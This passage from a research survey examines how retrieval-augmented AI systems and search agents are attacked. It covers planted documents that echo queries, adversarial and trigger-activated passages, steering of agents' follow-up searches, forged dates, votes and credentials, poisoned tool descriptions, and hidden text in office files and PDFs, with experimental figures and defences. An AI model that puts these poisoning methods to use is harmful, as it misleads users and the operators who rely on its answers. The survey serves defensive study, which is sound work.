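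They compared four search methods. BM25 counts the words a query and a document share, giving rare words more weight. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique, compares documents by which words tend to occur together. The third method is a hybrid that merges the BM25 and LSA rankings, and the fourth is BGE-small, a pretrained embedding model. In the results below, the only planted documents in the corpus for each query were the five planted for that query, which made up 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus. Exposure is the share of queries with at least one of these five documents in the top ten results. Ranking quality is measured with nDCG, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents come nearer the top.

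| Collection | Search method | Exposure | Ranking quality, clean | Ranking quality, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 100% | 0.662 | 0.255 |
| SciFact | LSA | 100% | 0.295 | 0.119 |
| SciFact | Hybrid | 100% | 0.465 | 0.183 |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 100% | 0.713 | 0.271 |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 87.6% | 0.308 | 0.181 |
| NFCorpus | LSA | 82.4% | 0.221 | 0.131 |
| NFCorpus | Hybrid | 91.0% | 0.267 | 0.160 |
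| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 98.8% | 0.345 | 0.205 |

Ranking quality fell by 40% to 62%, but genuine evidence often still appeared lower in the list. With hybrid search on SciFact, 54.7% of attacked queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 66.3% before the attack. The study tested only retrieval and had no language model read the results, so the exposure figures don't measure how often a model would give wrong answers or obey planted instructions.

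Planting more documents mainly pushed genuine ones down the rankings. On SciFact with hybrid search, a single planted document already gave 100% exposure, and planting five instead of one cut ranking quality from 0.328 to 0.183. On NFCorpus, the same increase raised exposure only from 88.9% to 91.0%.

An attacker will rarely know a question word for word, so Sung and colleagues also planted documents containing only two or four of its words. They picked these at random from the query's eligible terms, which were its distinct words of three or more characters, excluding very common words and words absent from the clean corpus. For the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight eligible terms, using two terms (19.9% of them on average) produced 39.5% exposure in hybrid search, and using four (39.7%) produced 89.5%. The attacker still planted five documents per query.

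Two words gave much higher exposure on NFCorpus, at 84.8%, but its queries have only about 2.5 eligible terms each. Two words cover all of those terms in 57.6% of the queries, and four words do in 90.7%, so an attacker with a fixed number of words often had all of a query's eligible terms.

The researchers then planted five documents for every query at once, which made planted text 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus. With LSA on NFCorpus, a query's own planted text reached the top ten slightly less often than before (80.5%), but planted text of some kind appeared for 96.6% of queries and took 7.2 of the ten places on average. Each query had only five planted documents of its own, so on average at least two of those places went to text written for other queries.

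A document that repeats a query contains nearly all of the query's words, so a simple filter might catch it. Sung and colleagues rejected any document whose word overlap with the query reached a set limit, giving rare words more weight. A 95% limit removed all the planted documents that repeated the full query. It also lowered ranking quality on the clean corpora, slightly on SciFact (from 0.465 to 0.440) and by half on NFCorpus (from 0.267 to 0.134). Many genuine articles contain both words of a two-word query, and the filter rejects those too.

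The filter also did worse against planted documents containing only four of the query's words, which still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries. Lowering the limit to 40% cut that to 5.3%, but clean ranking quality fell to 0.082. Reranking the results for variety did not reduce exposure. That method always keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so it can drop near-copies of a planted document and still pass one on.

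### Why repeating the question sometimes fails

Repeating the question worked much less well in some of Chang and colleagues' tests. On ArguAna, the set of debate arguments, it brought the planted text into the top five for only about 20% of questions.

Chang and colleagues planted one text per question and Sung and colleagues up to five, but the number planted explains little, since one was enough on SciFact. The text that follows the repeated question matters more. In the ArguAna test, it was a command unrelated to the subject, which moves the text's vector away from the question. When Chang and colleagues instead used a false claim about the subject after the repeated question, a single text reached the top five for 97% to 100% of questions on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, which each have millions of documents. The false claim alone reached the top five for 56%, 46% and 100%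 of questions, respectively.

However, unrelated text cannot be the whole explanation, because the instructions that Sung and colleagues appended were also off-topic and made almost no difference on SciFact. The competing documents probably explain much of the rest. ArguAna is full of closely matched arguments, while SciFact and NFCorpus were among the easiest collections in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Question length may also matter. Chang and colleagues report the repeated-question results by prefix length, which suggests that they shortened ArguAna's very long questions.

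### One passage for many questions

An attacker can also try to reach questions nobody has asked yet. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, made passages from one set of questions and tested them on another. This can work because of how vector scores average. If a search scores passages by the dot product, the average score of passage *p* over *n* questions equals its score against the questions' average vector *q̄*:

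(1/*n*) Σ (*q*ᵢ · *p*) = *q̄* · *p*

A passage close to *q̄* therefore scores well on average across the group of questions, but it still has to outscore the clean documents for each question separately.

Zhong and colleagues had full access to the search models. The results below are for Natural Questions, with 2.6 million clean passages. Each figure is the share of unseen questions for which at least one planted passage ranked in the top twenty.

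| Search model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, every model in the table returned planted text for at least half the questions. The 50 Contriever passages also worked in corpora they were not made for. In a collection of financial documents, they were returned for 94.1% of questions. When the passages had to contain a fixed false message, planted text was returned for fewer questions, 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

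These results are three years old, and the search models date from 2020 to 2022. The passages read as nonsense, which makes them easier to filter, and they hardly worked on any model except the one they were made for. They never reached the top twenty in BM25 keyword search. Newer attacks have overcome some of these limits. *VerTox* (2026) reports fluent text that still works on ranking models other than the one used to write it, but each text targets a single question.

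Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, tried to reach many questions without access to the search model's internals. Against a model called GTR-base, their 50 passages reached a much smaller share of questions: 5.2% on Natural Questions, 14.3% on the financial collection FiQA, 20.3% on SciDocs and 44.3% on NFCorpus. The SciDocs figure overstates the attack's reach, because that collection has no separate training questions and the attack was tested on the questions used to build it. Passages made for one collection reached at most 1.8% of questions in another. The wide transfer that Zhong and colleagues saw may therefore be a weakness of Contriever more than of vector search in general.

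Natural Questions ranges over every subject, while NFCorpus is about health, so 50 passages can cover more of the questions in NFCorpus. But NFCorpus is also hundreds of times smaller, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of subject range from that of corpus size.

Attackers can narrow the target to one topic. In a test in *TROPT* (2026), ten passages planted among the 8 million in MS MARCO reached the top ten results for most questions about Harry Potter that the attacker had not seen. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested topic attacks on only the 30% of questions that least resembled the others. The attacks still worked, although typical questions accounted for part of their overall success.

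Some ordinary documents, called hubs, are also retrieved for unusually many queries. They occur naturally in vector spaces with hundreds of dimensions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that hubs are retrieved for 20% to 50% of queries or more, and normal documents for 2% to 5%. The figure for normal documents is only possible in a small corpus. Each query returns *k* documents, so the average document in a corpus of *N* is retrieved for a share *k*/*N* of queries. If each query returns ten documents, that share is 0.01% in a corpus of 100,000, and an average of 2% requires a corpus of 500. In a large corpus, a planted passage retrieved for a fifth of all queries would therefore stand out to anyone who counts how often each document is retrieved.

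Passages tied to one topic are harder to spot by looking for hubs, which are items retrieved for unusually many queries. In experiments with images and audio, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) found that artificial hubs could reach many more queries than natural ones, and that defences designed for natural hubs did not work against hubs built around a single concept.

### Text retrieved only when a trigger appears

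Other attacks use planted text that is meant to enter the top-*k* results only when a question contains a chosen trigger. *Phantom* (2024) describes one such attack. Its simplest version never reached the top-*k*, so the attack needs text fitted to the search model. BadRAG, also from 2024, works similarly, and Zhang and colleagues note that it requires full access to the search model.

As *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, BadRAG's trigger can be a group of ordinary words, such as "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life" for questions about Republicans. People who ask about the subject then supply the trigger without knowing it.

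Triggers make planted text harder to find by testing. Suppose one question in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the operator checks the results for 500 randomly chosen questions. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and in that case the test would miss the planted text. Yet on a service that answers 100,000 questions a day, the text could reach the model about 100 times daily.

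### Rewriting and searching several times

A pipeline may rewrite a question, split it into smaller ones (decomposition), or expand it with related terms. Sending several queries for one question is called fan-out. The agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, writes three different queries at every step.

Rewriting a query can help the defender by removing a trigger or by moving the query away from the wording an attacker prepared for. It can also add a trigger that the user never typed. Luo and colleagues do not consider rewriting a reliable defence, because documents from the InceptionRAG attack were still retrieved after it.

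Planted text may also face less competition from good documents when a model rewrites the query. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared original questions with sets of queries generated by six language models. Searching with the original question found more of the relevant pages in every case, by about 7 to 13 percentage points. The comparison involved no planted text, but each relevant page that drops out of the results leaves a place for another document.

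Fan-out gives planted text more chances. If each search has exposure *e*, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* searches returns planted text is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵐ

An exposure of 5% per search becomes 40% over 10 searches and 76% over 28.

Searches for the same question are not independent, though. Ten identical searches of the same corpus return the same results, so the chance of finding planted text stays at 5%. Differences between questions also limit how much repeated searching raises the chance. Suppose planted text exists for only 10% of questions, and each search on those questions finds it half the time. The average chance per search is still 5%, but ten searches on the same question raise the overall chance to just under 10%, and more searches can't raise it above 10%.

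Correlation between searches can also help the attacker. If the ten searches cover separate parts of the subject and planted text never appears in more than one of them, the chance that at least one search returns it is 10 × 5% = 50%, which is higher than if the searches were independent. Decomposition deliberately makes the searches different, so it moves the chance towards 50%, while light rewording keeps it closer to 5%. Any estimate for a working system therefore has to come from whole sessions, not from multiplying the rate for a single search.

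Some agents must open a page from the search results before they can read it. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a search returns only titles, addresses and dates, so *e* is the chance that the search lists the planted page multiplied by the chance that the agent then opens it. The benchmark logs exactly what each model received, so exposure can be measured separately from the number of planted pages.

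More searches also bring in more genuine pages, which can dilute the influence of a planted one. Luo and colleagues describe an attack designed around this problem, called Breadcrumbing. A single planted page often lost influence as the agent followed up and cross-checked, but success rose significantly when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search.

### When retrieved text shapes the next query

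Agents that search in rounds base later queries partly on what they have read. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found this in searches with no attacker present. The agents based their first queries mainly on the conversation, then took more and more of the words in later queries from earlier results.

An attacker can reach the model with pages that don't match the user's question by steering the agent's later searches. Luo and colleagues describe KidnapRAG, in which one document matches the first search, another leads the agent to change its query, and a third supplies the false evidence. Only the first has to resemble what the user asked. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five planted documents to steer an agent's follow-up questions. Across 25 research questions, the final reports scored 26.4% on a measure of contamination that weights false claims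 by type.

In Luo and colleagues' product experiment, the attacker planted a buying guide as well as the two pages of test results. The guide agreed with the genuine reviews but also recommended an invented measure of quality. It didn't mention the attacker's product, and none of the three pages contained instructions. The agents then searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs where genuine coverage was good and 88% where it was thin. They always recommended the best product without the attack, but with it they recommended the attacker's product, which was third best, in 16% of runs with good coverage and 28% with thin coverage.

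No genuine page discusses an invented measure, so planted text about it has almost no competition in a search. The attacker has in effect created a rare query and led the agent to run it. With good coverage, 53% of runs first reached the test results through a follow-up search.

The attack could still work without follow-up searches, but it did so less often. When Luo and colleagues limited two of the models to one round of searching, the attacker's product came first in 5 of 80 runs, down from 10 with three rounds. The share of reports that mentioned the invented measure fell from 95% to 65%.

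One defense is to keep follow-up queries close to the original question. Pan and colleagues found that this reduced their contamination score from 38.5% to 18.3%, though they tested only ten questions. Luo and colleagues discarded any follow-up query whose vector was too far from that of the original question. This reduced the share of runs in which agents searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the agents recommended the attacker's product just as often, in 20% of runs. Many searches for the measure were similar enough to the original question to pass, and in many runs the first round had already returned the attacker's test results.

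## Metadata and other ranking signals as places to write

Many retrieval pipelines rank documents by more than their similarity to the question. They may favour recent pages, popular pages or pages from trusted sources, or use tags to narrow the search. Many of these signals are writable points, and outsiders can change some of them without permission to edit the document. On the software company's website, for example, readers can't edit the help articles, but their votes may decide whether an article about refunds outranks a false comment about refunds.

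| Signal | Who can usually write it | Does that person need edit rights to the document? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The document's author | Yes |
| Caption, tags | The author or uploader, and on some sites any user | Not where the site lets everyone add them |
| Date | Anyone who can save the document, since saving often updates it | Yes |
| Author name | Whoever names the account or writes the byline | Yes |
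| Signs of authority on the page, such as credentials | The document's author | Yes |
| Links | Anyone with a page to link from | No |
| Votes, ratings, reviews | Anyone with an account | No |
| Clicks | Anyone who uses the search | No |
| Tool name and description | The tool's publisher | Yes, to the tool's own listing |
| Access label, verified-source label | The operator | Outsiders cannot write it |

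Attackers can give the pages they plant any title, byline or credentials they like. They can also use links, votes and clicks to change how other people's documents rank.

### How a signal changes the ranking

A simple way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *s* is a signal between 0 and 1 and each *w* is the weight the operator gives it. Suppose the help assistant gives similarity a weight of 0.8 and freshness a weight of 0.2. Freshness is e^(−age/180), with age in days, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after 180 days.

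| Page | Similarity | Age | Freshness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.82 | 400 days | 0.11 | 0.656 + 0.022 = 0.68 |
| Planted | 0.74 | 1 day | 0.99 | 0.592 + 0.199 = 0.79 |

The planted page ranks higher even though it matches the question less well. To reach the top-*k*, it now has to beat the *k*-th best clean document on total score rather than on similarity alone.

A signal's weight limits how much it can raise a page's score. Freshness adds at most 0.2, the same as a 0.25 increase in similarity. A page about passwords with a similarity of 0.30 to the refund question can't score above 0.44, however new it is.

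The planted page's advantage also fades as both pages age, and it would fall behind the genuine one after about six months unless its author saved it again. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, note that most page updates are minor and that even correcting a typo can reset the date a page displays.

### False captions on genuine images

Some pipelines retrieve images with their captions and pass both to a model that can interpret pictures. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, tested an attack on such pipelines that changes only the captions. They model the ranking as a weighted sum of the question's similarity to the image and its similarity to the caption. An attacker who can't alter the image still controls the caption similarity. This could happen in product listings or news archives, where the operator may control the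 images but let other people write the text.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false captions, and Edemacu and Shokri selected ones that suited both the question and the image. They added one false caption per question and left the genuine entries in place. They used 230 questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and 2,511 from WebQA, both public datasets. They tested four search models and two answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The answering model received one image-caption pair for each MMQA question and two for each WebQA question. Accuracy below is the share of exactly correct answers, before and after the attack.

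| Dataset | Search model | False caption retrieved | Accuracy, BLIP-2 | Accuracy, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | CLIP | 40.4% | 44.8% → 31.3% | 59.6% → 41.3% |
| MMQA | FLAVA | 38.3% | 37.8% → 26.1% | 47.8% → 34.3% |
| MMQA | OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 44.8% → 29.1% | 59.1% → 38.7% |
| MMQA | SigLIP | 86.5% | 29.1% → 7.4% | 37.8% → 11.3% |
| WebQA | CLIP | 89.1% | 36.0% → 5.8% | 38.3% → 7.9% |
| WebQA | FLAVA | 89.1% | 36.8% → 6.1% | 39.1% → 7.9% |
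| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 94.1% | 34.5% → 4.5% | 39.4% → 6.3% |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 11.4% | 32.4% → 28.1% | 34.0% → 29.5% |

On WebQA, CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP still returned a genuine image for 53% to 65% of questions, but accuracy fell below 8%. So the answering models must often have been wrong even when a genuine image was retrieved alongside the false caption.

SigLIP had the highest exposure on MMQA and by far the lowest on WebQA. Without an attack, it found a correct image for only about 15% of questions on either dataset. The false captions may have done so well on MMQA because they had little competition from correct images, but that can't explain why they did so badly on WebQA.

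Edemacu and Shokri also report attack success rates of up to 91.6% on MMQA and 66.7% on WebQA. They counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared word for word in the false caption. For CLIP with BLIP-2 on MMQA, the success rate was 50.0%, although the search returned the false caption for only 40.4% of questions. Some answers must therefore have matched by coincidence, so the fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage.

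Rewording the questions barely changed retrieval. Checking whether captions matched their images would not have helped much either, because the false captions matched about as well as the genuine ones. An attacker who could overwrite the genuine caption might do even better, because the false caption would no longer have to compete with it.

### False and misleading dates

A date can influence a ranking even when the scoring formula does not include it. Fang and colleagues had seven language models, released in 2023 and 2024, rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then added a made-up publication date to the start of each passage and had the models rank the passages again. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated a year earlier than the one below it, back to 1926 for the top one.

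The average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and query set. Each year corresponded to one place in the ranking, so the passages in the new top ten had started up to 4.8 places lower on average than those they replaced, and one passage moved 95 places.

The design exaggerates the effect somewhat. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered it would have made its average date newer. The results for places 11 to 20 are more convincing, because their average date could have moved either way and in most cases it became more recent. In a separate test, the models chose between two equally relevant passages. When Fang and colleagues gave an old date to the preferred passage and a recent one to the other, the models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average.

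Operators still have good reasons to use dates. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents led GPT-4o to give wrong answers to 16 of 66 questions. Favouring the newest document reduced that to zero when the dates were correct. In a more realistic test, reranking with correct dates reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Incorrect dates can remove this benefit. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests the stored memories of AI agents, found that shuffling the timestamps cut one date-aware ranking method's score from 0.925 to 0.484, about the level of a search that ignored dates. Shuffling resembles a fault more than an attack, since an attacker would only need to change one document's date.

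### Moving documents that belong to someone else

Suppose the help assistant replaces freshness with the share of readers who voted a page useful, again with a weight of 0.2. A genuine article has a similarity of 0.82 and 12 votes, all favourable, so it scores 0.656 + 0.2 = 0.86. A planted comment has a similarity of 0.74 and 70% favourable votes, so it scores 0.592 + 0.14 = 0.73. The attacker then uses 24 accounts to vote against the article. Its favourable share drops to a third and its score falls to 0.72, below the comment's.

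The attacker lowered the threshold that the comment had to beat, without editing the article or changing the comment's own score. Adding clean documents never lowers that threshold. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a model of how a few false reviews affect a rating system, separately measures how far the worst item rises and how far the best one falls.

An attacker may need very few votes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examined a fact-checking system in which members of the public rate one another's notes. Fewer than ten extra ratings would have got up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores accepted as helpful. In some cases, a "Not Helpful" rating raised a note's score. These calculations used a fixed set of ratings, so they leave out how other users would react once a note appeared. They also cover only fact-checking notes, not how far votes could change what a retrieval pipeline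 returns.

Links and clicks affect a weighted score in the same way. An attacker can link to a planted page from other sites, or search for a phrase and repeatedly click the same result. The effect depends on the weights and on how well the operator detects fake activity.

### Signs of authority

A page that looks authoritative can influence both its search ranking and the model that reads it. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested the second effect on 13 models with 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top search results with pages promoting a product or service, and counted the attack as successful when the model recommended it.

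A single page with a plausible institutional address and invented credentials succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. Three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%, and three that cited one another in 37.2%. A false claim that appeared only in the short summary shown with a search result, which a page's owner can write, succeeded in 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 75% of cases with the three pages that cited one another.

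The attack succeeded more often when the planted pages came from more sources, but repeating the same source didn't help, and the pages' position in the results made little difference. An attacker who can set up several apparently unrelated websites therefore gains more than one who posts the same page several times. Chen and colleagues inserted the pages directly into the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether false credentials help a page get retrieved.

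A document's format may matter more than its source's apparent authority. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents adopted 61.0% of false claims from sources that appeared highly authoritative and 46.2% from those that appeared to have little authority. When the format varied instead, the agents adopted 61.0% of false claims presented as academic papers and 37.5% of those presented as social posts. An attacker can copy the layout of a paper without access to a journal.

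### Writing pages for answer engines

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing pages so that they feature more prominently in a language model's answers. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2024 paper. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), they reported that pages became more visible when writers added citations, statistics and authoritative references. Businesses use the same techniques for honest marketing.

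Later work automated the editing and tested it on more systems, but most experiments keep the set of candidate pages fixed, so they measure how the model uses a page it has already received, not whether the edit helps the search find it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, adds that results on commercial systems depend on the engine, the date, the user's location and the wording of the question.

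In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial operation instead. They paid a Chinese GEO company to publish two articles about a fictitious business, then traced the accounts that posted them to a network of other accounts. Their analysis covers 1,985 accounts on three platforms and 466,357 articles they judged to be paid promotion. Most of the accounts had almost no readers. The median on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, was nine followers, so the network must rely on search engines and AI assistants to find its articles.

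The titles of the network's recommendation articles contain the kinds of signals a ranking might reward. Of the 28,317 that its main accounts posted on Bilibili in 2026, 51% had the year in the title, up from 11% in 2021, and half repeated the key term a buyer would search for. The same accounts rarely put the year in their non-promotional posts, which suggests that they add it on purpose, though nothing in the data shows that it works.

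The researchers asked nine AI assistants the kinds of questions these articles are meant to answer. Accounts in the network wrote 4.5% of the 1,580 pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2% if apparent copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that names one of the network's clients is included, though some of those pages are genuine coverage.

The assistants directly cited only 17 of the 453 accounts that had promoted the clients in question on two of the platforms. Thirteen were among the 62 accounts on Baijiahao, which belongs to the search company Baidu, and four were among the 391 on Bilibili. Baidu's assistant drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao. The platform therefore seems to strongly affect whether an account is cited, although accounts on the two platforms may differ in other ways.

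In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. Tang and colleagues found no link between how many articles promoted a client and how often the assistants named it. They didn't measure what the assistants would have said without the articles, so the 52% doesn't show how well the articles worked.

### Descriptions of tools

AI agents also choose between tools, which are programs they can call to do things like check the weather or fetch a file. Each tool has a name, a description written by its publisher, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. If there are too many tools to show the model at once, the agent can search their descriptions as it would search documents. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an attacker needs no access to a user's computer, only a published tool server that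 the user installs.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave models five similar tools for each of ten tasks, so an average tool was chosen about 20% of the time. After the attacker rewrote a tool's name and description, using feedback on how often models chose it, its average selection rate rose to between 34% for Llama 3.1 and 82% for DeepSeek. Adding a fixed passage of unsupported praise to the original description raised the rate even more on five of the six models.

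The attack is harder when the user wants a tool from a particular provider. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave models one legitimate tool and one controlled by an attacker. Each figure below is the share of 50 trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

| What the attacker's tool had | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
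|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied description only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description claiming approval or security, matching inputs | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |
| Copied name and description, matching inputs | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

In the last case, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification in the other 94% of trials. A copied description had no effect by itself. In Sneh and colleagues' experiments, however, all five tools could do the job, so a more persuasive description could determine the choice.

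Both experiments showed the model every tool, so neither measured how a large catalogue affects exposure. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that similarity between the request and the description was the strongest predictor of which tool a model chose, so a false description can benefit from matching the request, as planted text in a document can. It may also face weak competition, since *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a review that found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of 856 tool descriptions.

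### Fields that only the operator can write

Metadata can also reduce the number of reachable points. Suppose the help assistant gives every support ticket an access label, so that only staff and the customer who wrote it can retrieve it. The tickets still contain 600,000 writable fields, but none can reach another customer's question. A malicious ticket could still reach staff who use the assistant. If the company also restricts refund answers to articles with a verified-source label, public comments can't reach those answers either. Outsiders can still change the order of the articles by voting, but they can't supply any of the text. However, the assistant will also miss a customer's comment that correctly answers a question the staff haven't covered.

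A label used only as a ranking bonus protects less. With the weights used above, a verified page gets an extra 0.2, so an unverified page has to be 0.25 more similar to the question to outrank it. Where no verified page covers the subject, a planted page doesn't need that extra similarity.

The protection also works only if outsiders can't write the label. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) describes documents whose opening lines record who verified them and when they expire. If the pipeline trusts those lines and the operator doesn't check them against a separate record, anyone who can edit the file could add a false verification. Tools have the same weakness because their descriptions can include false claims of official approval, and Anbiaee and colleagues argue that agents should check a tool's provider instead of trusting its name. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) points out that even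 a label outsiders can't forge doesn't stop an insider with valid credentials.

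## What parsing, chunking, summarising and storing add or remove

Pipelines rarely give the model a document in the form its author saved. Any step between the saved file and the finished prompt can remove or weaken planted text. Some steps also create new places to plant text, or copies that remain after someone deletes the original.

| Step | Input and output | Who can influence it | Effect on planted text |
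|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, text recognition | File or image → plain text | Whoever made the file | Adds text that people can't see, loses some that they can |
| Chunking | Plain text → short passages | The author, through length and layout | Splits some of it, duplicates what falls in an overlap |
| Embedding | Passage → vector | The author, through wording | Adds and removes no text, but affects which questions find it |
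| Graph extraction | Passages → entities, relations and descriptions | Anyone whose document the pipeline indexes | Adds a second route to the model |
| Summarising | Long text → short text | The author of any part of it | Drops or dilutes some, keeps the rest without its source |
| Reranking | Search results → shorter list | Authors of the candidate passages | Removes passages that answer the question poorly |
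| Context assembly | Ranked passages → finished prompt | Authors of long or numerous passages | Cuts whatever doesn't fit |
| Caching | Question and answer → stored answer | Anyone who asks a question | Repeats an affected answer without a new search |
| Memory | Conversation or tool output → saved note | Users, and authors of anything the agent reads | Turns passing text into stored text |

To reach the model by the usual route, planted text has to survive every step, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose parsing keeps the text 90% of the time, the search finds one of its chunks in 60% of those cases, the reranker keeps half of what the search finds, and 90% of what remains fits in the prompt. Exposure is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 24%. Leaving the reranker out of an experiment would raise the measured figure to 49%.

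### Text that people never see

A parser reads a file directly, so it can extract text that a person viewing the file in Word or a browser doesn't see. An office file is a package of marked-up text that stores hidden slides, speaker notes and image descriptions alongside the visible words. A parser that collects all the text includes these, and the model receives them as ordinary prose.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) measured this mismatch in ten widely used programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li put a unique marker in each place where a file can hold text, ran the programs and checked which markers came out. In 31 kinds of place, at least one program's output differed from what a person sees in the default view, and every program had at least one such mismatch. In 19 of the 31, programs gave the model text that people can't see, and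 in the other 12 they dropped visible text. PowerPoint extraction mostly added invisible text, while Word extraction mostly lost visible text such as headers, footers and footnotes.

Parsing can also change the meaning of visible text before it reaches the model. On a test slide, four of the five PowerPoint parsers returned the text boxes in an order no reader would follow, which could swap the parties in a sentence about who must compensate whom. Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers returned a stored value of 1,000,000 where Excel displayed $1,000.

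Such files are hard to filter because legitimate files have the same features. Among 2,229 real files, mostly from government sources, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. In 7% of spreadsheets, a number format materially changed a displayed value.

Li then built five misleading files and gave each to eight chat assistants and coding agents ten times. The systems adopted the attacker's reading without noting any discrepancy in 64% of trials, and the rate ranged from 22% for Google's Antigravity to 100% for Gemini. Because Li used only one file per type of attack, the results are better evidence of which systems can fail than of how often they would. Li also gave the files directly to the systems, so the chance of exposure was fixed at 100%.

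Hidden text can also get past a human reviewer. A support agent could open a customer's attachment, see an ordinary invoice and approve it, while the pipeline indexes an invisible note about 90-day refunds. Counting each attachment as one writable point therefore understates how many places its author can insert text.

PDFs and web pages can both show a reader different text from what the model receives. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes earlier work in which comments in a web page's code were invisible on the displayed page but stayed in the text supplied to the model, and altered fonts made a PDF display different characters from the ones a parser extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) adds that a PDF can mislead without hidden text. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the loaders that bring files into a retrieval pipeline.

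Parsing can also remove planted text. The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) has optional steps that neutralise hidden and off-screen elements and strip invisible characters before indexing. Rendering each page as an image and having a model read it also leaves out most text that a person couldn't see, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text. It also gives attackers more places to plant text, because words in photographs become part of the corpus.

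### What chunking and reranking do to older attacks

Many attacks tune a whole document to match a question. Chunking can then put the text that matches the question in one chunk and the false answer in another. A reranker may discard both chunks, because it scores each passage together with the question and ranks passages higher when they answer the question on their own.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three published attacks on a pipeline with only search and a language model, then on one that also had chunking and reranking. They also tested CRCP, an attack they designed for the whole pipeline, whose planted text still makes sense after being split. They used three search models, two rerankers (MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base) and chunks of 128, 256 or 512 characters. The figures below are attack success rates with GPT-4o before and after adding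 chunking and reranking.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% → 13.3% | 87.6% → 16.7% | 85.3% → 15.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% → 15.1% | 85.3% → 15.3% | 89.3% → 15.7% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% → 32.2% | 93.8% → 34.8% | 90.1% → 35.8% |
| CRCP | 92.8% → 92.2% | 92.6% → 91.8% | 90.1% → 89.2% |

Five other language models gave similar results. With the full pipeline, the older attacks succeeded in 12% to 37% of cases and CRCP in 89% to 96%.

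The size of the drop depends on chunk size, and these chunks were very small. A 512-character chunk holds roughly 85 words, and a 128-character chunk about 20. OpenAI's default chunk of 800 tokens holds several hundred words, enough to keep a typical planted comment whole, so a pipeline with chunks of that size would split fewer of the older attacks' texts.

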